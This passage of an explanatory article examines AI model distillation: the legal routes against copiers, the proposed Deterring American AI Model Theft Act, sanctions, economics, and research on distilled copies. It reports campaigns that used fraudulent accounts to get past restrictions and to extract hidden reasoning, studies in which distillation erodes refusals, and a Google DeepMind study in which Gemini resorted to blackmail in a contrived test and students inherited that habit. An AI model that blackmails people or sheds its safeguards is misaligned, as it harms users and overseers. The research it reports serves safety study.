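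One ruling suggests that answers available to anyone can, in large enough numbers, be protected as a trade secret. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, a company accused a competitor of collecting huge numbers of life insurance quotes from its website. Anyone could request a quote, but the quotes came from a private database, and the competitor had allegedly taken enough of them to threaten the company's business. A federal appeals court allowed the trade secret claim to proceed.

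This resembles distillation, in which each answer is harmless but the collection is valuable. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling applies to distillation, because it concerned records in a database and the company also alleged copying of its code. A student model trained on Gemini's answers doesn't contain a copy of any Google database. The distinction is sensible, but a court might care more about the collection's value to a competitor.

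Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. Two months later, OpenAI reported that a group of accounts had got its models to reproduce reasoning that it hides from customers. This part of Sokhansanj's argument is now weaker, because a company that withholds its reasoning traces from everyone has a fair claim to be keeping them secret.

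Google says it protected Gemini's traces from the campaign of 100,000 prompts. If that is right, the senders never got the secret, so Google would not have much of a trade secret claim. Prosecutors could still consider a charge of attempted theft, since the Economic Espionage Act covers attempts.

### When the account is false

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a police database in return for money had not broken this law. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose.

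A customer who opens a Gemini account honestly and trains a rival model on the answers is in much the same position. Google let the customer ask the questions and objects only to the purpose. Sokhansanj concludes that breaking the terms of service generally does not by itself amount to computer fraud.

That changes once a provider has shut the customer out. A copier who returns under a false name, or hides behind someone else's connection, is bypassing a barrier rather than just misusing permission. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's login details on a state website to extract protected records. The comparison isn't perfect, because a copier may invent an identity instead of borrowing one, and Gemini's answers aren't somebody else's private records.

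Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours strong action against Chinese copiers, also says that computer fraud law may suit these cases better than trade secret law. But it says prosecutions would probably achieve little, because American courts would struggle to enforce charges against people in China.

Another possibility is wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that tricking someone into a deal can be fraud even if the deceiver doesn't intend to cause a financial loss. Paying for every answer might therefore not be a defense for a copier who lied to get an account. But the defendants in that case obtained money, and a court would have to decide whether a model's answers count as property.

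| Legal route | What the claim rests on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Using the answers to build a model, or opening fake accounts | It binds only those who accepted the terms, and the loss is hard to prove |
| Copyright | Copying | An answer usually has no human author, and Google doesn't claim to own it |
| Trade secrets | Copying that reveals something hidden | Ordinary answers aren't secret |
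| Computer fraud | Deceptive access | Breaking the terms is generally not enough |
| Wire fraud | Deceptive access | Answers may not count as property |

Legal claims based on deception look more promising than claims based on copying, but they may not help Google here. GTIG defines extraction as starting with legitimate access, and it hasn't said that the senders of the 100,000 prompts used false accounts.

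None of the rulings above was about distillation. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit that came closer, in which a company claimed that jailbreaking its model amounted to taking trade secrets. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a court ruled on it.

### Why its critics call it theft

People who call distillation theft usually begin with the cost of building the original model. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, objects that foreign competitors benefit from American research without making a comparable investment. A member of Congress made a similar complaint to CyberScoop, saying that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation attacks encourage stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

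On this view, the method of access makes things worse. GTIG observes that thieves of advanced technology once had to break into a company's network, but with AI models they can now use the API. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused had opened thousands of fraudulent accounts, which suggests they knew Anthropic would have refused them.

The fact that Google still has Gemini is a common but weak argument against calling the copying theft. If a company's secret formula ends up with a rival, the company still has the formula, but most people would say that the rival stole it.

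A better reply is that the copier received only the answers it paid for, though paying for something doesn't always include the right to reproduce it. A cinema ticket, for example, lets someone watch a film but not record it. But copyright protects the film even from people who never bought a ticket, while Gemini's answers have little protection beyond Google's contract with its customers. The critics are in effect arguing that the law should protect the effort that went into a model, which at present it mostly doesn't.

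### Did the AI companies do the same?

AI companies trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, usually without asking. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's talk of theft "somewhat loaded" for this reason. After Anthropic published its accusations in February, Elon Musk said that Anthropic itself had stolen training data on a massive scale.

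Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, makes the same charge against the American government. The government calls it fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, when American companies train models on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese companies train models on American output. Klaassen thinks these positions are inconsistent.

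On copyright, the American companies are in a more awkward position than the distillers. The books and articles the companies collected had human authors and therefore owners, while most of the answers that distillers collect have neither. Lawsuits over whether training on the books was lawful are still under way.

In February, Google and Anthropic replied that they object only to distillation without permission. This answers the complaint that the companies condemn a method they use themselves, but not the complaint about scraping, because the people who wrote the scraped texts hadn't given permission either.

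Just Security offers a fuller defence, although it doesn't speak for the companies. It concedes that scraping may often have violated websites' terms, but says that the campaigns reported in February used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions. It adds that authors can sue American AI companies in American courts. Above all, it argues that the government has a security interest in keeping American AI out of the hands of China's military, however the companies behaved.

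The point about fraudulent accounts is a good objection to deception, but not to distillation. A company that distils Gemini under its own name has done roughly what a scraper does when it ignores a website's terms. The security argument gives the government a reason to act against particular Chinese companies, but it would be just as strong if their conduct were legal, so it can't show that the conduct is theft. It also doesn't apply to a company in France or Brazil that copies Gemini.

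Google's terms contain a smaller imbalance. When developers use the free version of the Gemini API, Google may use their prompts and Gemini's responses to improve its own machine learning technology. This doesn't apply to paying customers, or to developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A start-up on the free version may help to train Google's next model, while the terms forbid it to train a competing model on the same conversations. The start-up agreed to this arrangement when it accepted Google's terms, as did any distiller who accepted them.

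### The Bard episode

According to Ars Technica, The Information reported in 2023 that Google's own team had been accused of training Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, partly on ChatGPT's answers. The answers allegedly came from ShareGPT, a public website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations.

Jacob Devlin, a senior AI researcher at Google, told the company's leaders that this broke OpenAI's terms, and then left for OpenAI. Google denied the accusation, but reportedly stopped using the conversations. The denial and the report are hard to reconcile unless, for example, the team experimented with the conversations but never used them for the released version of Bard.

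Even if the accusation was true, it isn't obvious that Google broke a contract. The conversations were already public, so Google didn't need an OpenAI account to collect them. A company that trained a model on Gemini answers from a public website could make the same argument to Google.

The episode also differs from the campaign of 100,000 prompts because nobody accused Google of sending ChatGPT large numbers of questions or trying to expose its hidden reasoning. It is still embarrassing for Google, because its general terms now forbid people to build models with its AI-generated content, and the ban isn't limited to those who asked the questions.

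### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main proposal in Congress has the word "theft" in its name. H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 15 April. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga as lead sponsor and John Moolenaar as an original cosponsor. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

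Despite its name, the bill wouldn't make distillation theft. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that most of the bill is about gathering evidence. The government would have 180 days to determine which "entities of concern" had extracted capabilities from leading American models, and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would report to Congress 30 days later and update the report every year for three years. It would also publish a list of the attackers, recommend defences and set up a confidential channel for AI companies to share information with the government.

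Officials led by the Commerce Department would then vote on whether to put each attacker on the Entity List, a trade blacklist of organisations that can't receive certain American technology without a licence. The president could also choose to freeze an attacker's assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. Just Security supports this flexibility because the president could offer to hold back sanctions in return for an end to the copying.

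The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. It could also become part of the annual defence bill, which would still need the approval of both chambers and the president.

Supporters want changes too. The Center for Data Innovation thinks existing laws are probably too weak to stop copying on an industrial scale, but wants the bill amended so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* asks for amendments, including some on cooperation within the industry. In October, members of both parties proposed a separate, milder bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation, Johnson reports.

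In May 2025, before any of these bills, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, went further and recommended that Congress "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". Such a law would let AI companies decide what is a crime by editing their terms. If it were passed, a student who used Google's AI-generated text to train a spam filter for a class project could be breaking the law under Google's current general terms.

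### Blacklists and sanctions without a new law

Just Security argues that even without H.R. 8283, the Commerce Department could put the accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, on the Entity List. It would need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that they had acted against American security or foreign policy interests. If they kept copying, the president could declare an emergency and impose sanctions, first on individual engineers and the sellers of fraudulent accounts, and finally on the companies themselves.

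By autumn, the government had apparently not taken these steps. In October, AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) was still urging the administration to use its powers, and Hansen called for Entity List sanctions a month later.

Blacklisting might not achieve much. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic nevertheless named Zhipu among those responsible for distillation campaigns in September 2026. A listing makes it harder to buy American chips, but it doesn't stop a company from getting a model's answers through a reseller. Blacklisted Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get round the restrictions.

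Full sanctions would hurt more, but they are also riskier for the United States, because China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions would work better as a punishment or bargaining tool than as a way to stop distillation, and favors putting more effort into finding fraudulent accounts.

### What open-model developers fear

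Developers of open models, including Lambert, worry that measures against Chinese copiers will also hurt them. Sokhansanj shares this concern and warns that new rights over a model's answers would concentrate AI in a few companies, which could block others from learning from their models while still learning from everyone else.

H.R. 8283 targets foreign "entities of concern" that distill American closed models, so it would not target an American university that distilled an open model. Even Michael Kratsios of the White House has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

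The terms of service are a more immediate problem for these developers because they already apply. The s1 researchers trained an open model on 1,000 of Gemini's reasoning traces and published the result. A group that wanted to repeat the experiment with a current Gemini model would first have to decide whether the new model competes with Google's products, and a cautious university lawyer might well advise against it.

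Sanctions could also cause trouble for the many American companies and researchers that build on Chinese models whose licences let anyone use them. Just Security expects full sanctions to raise "hard questions" for such companies. Alibaba, one of the six companies in the agencies' advisory, makes the Qwen models that researchers used as students in many distillation experiments. If the government sanctioned Alibaba, American companies and researchers would need to know whether they could still download the next Qwen model.

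## Why does copying matter to AI developers and to the public?

Copying makes it harder for AI developers to earn back what they spend on a leading model. The public has less directly at stake. Some people may encounter copies that lack the original's safeguards, but many benefit when good models become cheap and widely available.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) also sees developers and service providers as the ones at risk. It says that extraction does not typically expose users' conversations, stop a service from working or corrupt its answers. The defences do affect users, though, through measures such as hidden reasoning traces and identity checks. GTIG's assurance covers only the service that Google runs, not what somebody might do with a copy.

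### Earning back the cost of a model

American labs spend billions of dollars on computing to train models and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, as Just Security explains. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model, charges $12 per million tokens and pays $4 to produce them. It has to sell 125 trillion tokens to break even. If a rival has the same running costs but spent only $100 million, because it trained its model partly on the lab's answers, it can charge $5 and break even after 100 trillion tokens. At that price, the lab would have to sell 1,000 trillion.

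The lab itself would have sold the rival the answers used to copy its model. An order the size of the Gemini campaign might bring in $30,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of the model. The lab can't easily offer answers to customers without also offering them to copiers.

A tenfold saving is probably far more than 100,000 answers could provide. Leads also fade without copying. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. It argues that Anthropic's real protection is Claude Code, which companies have built into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. A competitor that copies a model's abilities doesn't also gain those customers.

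Still, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that some companies were reconsidering their spending on AI and looking at cheaper models.

### What a developer can do about it

To deter copying, a developer can hide more of what its model produces. Google already does this with Gemini's reasoning, which hurts developers who used the reasoning traces to find errors. Hiding the traces may prevent less copying than it seems to, since Javaheri and colleagues found that a student model could learn a good deal from summaries.

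Developers could also introduce stricter identity checks, as Anthropic has. These mainly burden students, security researchers and start-ups, who are least able to put up with delays and paperwork, while a large copying operation can pay a reseller to handle the checks.

A more drastic step is to keep the best model out of the API and offer it only in the developer's own products. The developer can then control what users see and limit how fast they work. But it loses the fees of companies that would have built on the model, and those companies may turn to a competitor. Copying could also continue through shared subscriptions like those the three US agencies described.

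OpenAI also wants to compete on price. In July 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that distillation was ultimately a technical question and that OpenAI aimed to be the cheapest choice for any task, Semafor reported. He was counting on the company's own chips and data centres, and argued that open models aren't "magically cheap" because every model runs on the same hardware.

That argument is fair for the cost of running a model, but a lab's prices also have to cover its research, and a copier has less research to pay for. Low prices also favour companies with a lot of capital. Google, which announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios, can afford a price war that would ruin a small developer. Competing on price is the most attractive of the four options for customers, at least while several companies can still afford to compete.

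### Smaller firms with sensitive data

No published case yet supports Hultquist's warning to NBC News about smaller companies' custom AI tools, but one experiment shows how cheaply someone could copy a specialised model.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) treated Meditron-7B, a medical model, as if they could reach it only through an API. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and used 25,000 of the answers to train an open Llama model with eight billion weights. The resulting model cost about $12 and answered ordinary medical questions much as Meditron did.

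The low cost makes sense, because a narrow model has less to copy. Gudibande and colleagues likewise found that a model learned facts better from a small, targeted set of examples than from a large, general one. So the 100,000 prompts might cover most of what a specialised tool does, even though they could copy only a little of Gemini. But Meditron is small by current standards, and its medical knowledge comes largely from published sources. Jahan and Sun did not test whether a copier could recover a firm's private records or trading strategies.

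A small firm may know its customers personally, which gives it one advantage over Google. If its tool has 200 business users, 25,000 questions average 125 per user, so a single user who sends them all should be easy to notice. The firm could also keep its most sensitive records in a separate database that the model can access only for users with permission. A copier could then learn how the model answers, but could not extract records it was never trained on.

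### Do copies lose the original's safeguards?

GTIG gives the example of an adversary who copies a coding model to use its abilities "in an environment without guardrails". Anthropic likewise says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that American companies build, such as those meant to keep models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Some of a provider's safeguards, such as classifiers and account checks, are separate from the model, so training on the model's answers can't reproduce them. The model's habit of refusing harmful requests could carry over, but a copier who asks only useful questions collects few refusals, so the new model gets little training in refusing.

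The copy may even lose an existing habit of refusing. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the model's weights. Training on thousands of harmless examples in which every answer starts with help can overwrite that opening refusal.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in three small models that already refused many harmful requests. The researchers distilled them from larger models of the same families, using a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of attempts to obtain harmful answers that succeeded on two tests.

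| Student | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | SORRY-Bench, before | SORRY-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 41.0 |

All three became less safe, by amounts that varied widely with the model and the test. The training examples behind these results used the usual chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers during training, Gemma's score on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%, though Llama's on HarmBench still reached 29.8%. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which an API customer rarely sees. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, with no teacher, also weakened refusals, so the damage doesn't depend on the probabilities.

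Training on reasoning can have a similar effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that after harmless training on mathematics or programming, some models justified fulfilling harmful requests by assuming in their reasoning that the user had good intentions. The senders of the 100,000 prompts wanted examples of reasoning from Gemini.

The result was more dramatic in the medical experiment, where the student gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 66% for its teacher, Meditron, and 46% for the Llama model before training. But the handwritten test set had only 50 prompts. And because Meditron was often unsafe itself, some of the student's unsafe behaviour may have come from imitating it rather than from failing to learn its refusals.

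Including refusals in the training data doesn't necessarily make a copied model safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes student models that became less safe after training on a teacher model's refusals. Its explanation is that the students learned the surface features of the refusals without the principles behind them.

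A developer who wants a safe student has better methods. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), researchers used a teacher that had learned safety during pre-training and supervised the students on the students' own answers. About 12% of attacks succeeded against two Llama students from a different model family, even after further fine-tuning. The other methods tested did worse, though the students were still less robust than the teacher. A copier with only an API account would struggle to do the same with Gemini, but it could give its own model ordinary safety training.

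Anthropic's claim is therefore well supported for a copy whose developer does nothing more about safety, but weaker for one whose developer trains it further before release. If the developer publishes the weights, others can remove the safeguards whether or not the model began as a copy. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. Distillation therefore adds to the danger of an open model only if it makes the model more capable of something harmful.

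### Habits that survive filtering

Students seem to pick up some other traits of their teachers easily. In June 2026, Josh Engels, Neel Nanda and their team published Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning), which studied three odd behaviors of Gemini. It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

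The student was the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash. The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data and prepared four sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because the student and the prompts stayed the same, any difference in behaviour had to come from the answers.

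Blackmail and confusion about the date persisted when the student learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it learned from Olmo's data. The student's scores also moved toward the teacher's with the two Chinese teachers. Distress, however, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

For two unwanted traits, replacing the answers linked to the trait worked better than deleting them. When the team deleted the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date, the student doubted the date almost as often as before. When they kept those prompts but used Olmo's answers to them, the doubt disappeared. They got the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Apparently, the student falls back on related habits from the remaining answers unless replacement answers show it a different way to behave.

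This doesn't yet tell us much about a rival's copy, because teacher and student both came from the Gemini family, and a shared origin can strongly affect what a student picks up. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme had trained student models only on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls, and the students developed the same preference. This hidden transfer occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model.

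In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) therefore used teacher and student models from different families. In the blackmail test, a model finds emails about an affair that it could use as leverage. A version of Nvidia's Nemotron chose blackmail in 4.7% of trials. Google's open model Gemma 4 nearly always did, and after Nemotron was trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, its rate rose to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data did not change the rate, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's reduced it to 8.7%.

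Conmy also tested whether Chinese censorship would transfer, with Alibaba's Qwen as the teacher and a small Llama model as the student. Even after a filter had removed every example that touched on sensitive Chinese topics, the student denied about 35% of documented facts on those topics, up from about 1% before training. The filter had removed only four of the 20,000 examples, so most of the effect must have come from answers about other things. Blackmail, however, did not transfer to either of two smaller students, perhaps because they couldn't handle the scenario well enough.

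### How a copy can lose refusals and keep bad habits

The two sets of findings seem to conflict, because in one students lose a trait their teachers have, and in the other they inherit traits nobody wanted. An experiment in Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* helps to reconcile them. They fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and tracked seven behaviours, including refusing harmful requests, using bold type and presenting both sides of an argument. For each behaviour, they removed the examples that seemed most responsible for it and trained the model again.

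At a tenth of the data, this worked no better than removing examples at random, except that refusals became much rarer. A model trained only on programming problems still learned to present both sides, but it did not become more likely to refuse.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these behaviours already exist in the base model as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any training on helpful answers brings them out. Refusal depends on specific training. A copier who collects Gemini's answers to maths and programming questions would miss that training but still get thousands of examples of how Gemini behaves. The student model could then refuse less often than Gemini while sharing some of its worst behaviours.

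This explanation is only partly established. Rosser and Lee used one small model and a shortened training process. One behaviour, telling users that their feelings are valid, doesn't fit it well, because it also seemed to need teaching but filtering didn't remove it. The general character can't explain everything either, because in Google DeepMind's experiment blackmail depended on which teacher wrote the answers.

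Someone copying a model doesn't know in advance which habits to look for. Conmy reduced the Llama student's denials to about 5% by adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, but only after discovering the problem.

### Chips or answers?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China to preserve its lead in computing power. Anthropic, which supports these controls, says distillation undermines them by giving Chinese labs another way to catch up. It also says distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. In its view, people who see rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed overlook how much of that progress came from American models.

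These claims partly conflict. The more a lab can achieve with copied answers, the less its shortage of chips holds it back. Distillation needs few chips, because the provider's computers generate the answers and fine-tuning a student model on them can take under half an hour, as it did for s1. A lab needs far more computing power for pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Anthropic is right that chip controls limit what a copier can build, but the controls do little to stop the copying.

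Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. If Epoch AI's rough guess about the gain from distillation is right, copying could make up for much of that gap, though American labs also benefit from distilling their own models.

Someone who mainly wants to keep China behind might still do better to focus on chips. Interconnected argues that a shortage of good training data is much easier to fix than an inability to make advanced chipmaking machines. It also says that delayed or restricted releases of American models are unlikely to change much.

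The three agencies consider distillation more important than Interconnected does. They call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy and say it makes development considerably faster and also cheaper. If they are right, ending it would hurt those companies more than Interconnected expects. But the agencies' advisory doesn't measure the effect, and Interconnected's visits to the labs gave it some direct knowledge of why they copy. According to the newsletter, labs inside large companies such as Alibaba had less need to copy because they had other data. Alibaba has since been accused too, a possibility the newsletter had left open.

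American policy on chips has been inconsistent. In January 2026, the Trump administration relaxed rules on selling certain advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to commercial buyers in China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The following month, according to Just Security, a senior official said DeepSeek was believed to have trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese labs also use data centres in Southeast Asia. Closing these routes would probably slow the labs more than blocking another 100,000 prompts, but a provider can close fraudulent accounts without waiting for the government to settle its chip policy.

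Interconnected even suggests that allowing some distillation might keep a competitor behind, because a student model can't surpass its teacher. But it also notes that people build these models and that capable engineers can go beyond what they copied, which weakens the argument. A lab could use distillation to catch up and then improve its model through its own research.

The military argument is more serious. Researchers have found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security. Better models could therefore help the Chinese armed forces, however the models gained their abilities. This is a reason to care about distillation in China, but it hardly applies to a company elsewhere that copies Gemini to make a cheaper chatbot.

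### What the public gains when abilities spread

The clearest public benefit of copying is cheaper models. If a rival can offer something close to Gemini for half the price, a school or small business may be able to afford uses that Google's prices ruled out. Google's customers also gain if it lowers its prices in response. Brockman said that customers had begun to care about price only in the previous three months, and he was discussing it partly because of pressure from Chinese models.

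There is also a security case for openness. In the summer of 2026, while the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation published a joint statement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) summarises its argument that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. The coalition also warned that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders couldn't inspect. Some members profit when open models spread, including Nvidia, which sells chips to run them. But the argument about inspection is sound, as Conmy's experiment shows. It used models that anyone can run, and in one case the teacher's answers cost about $3 and the training $30, before the cost of filtering.

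These benefits don't require unauthorised copying. Conmy used open models as teachers, and companies can compete with models they developed themselves or distilled with permission. Unauthorised distillation adds to the benefits only where it makes the available models better or cheaper than they would otherwise be, and the size of that improvement is disputed.

Copying could also reduce the benefits later. If labs expect rivals to copy each new model before it has earned back its cost, they may spend less on the next one or keep it for their own products. So far, labs have kept investing enormous sums despite the copying, which suggests it hasn't discouraged them much.
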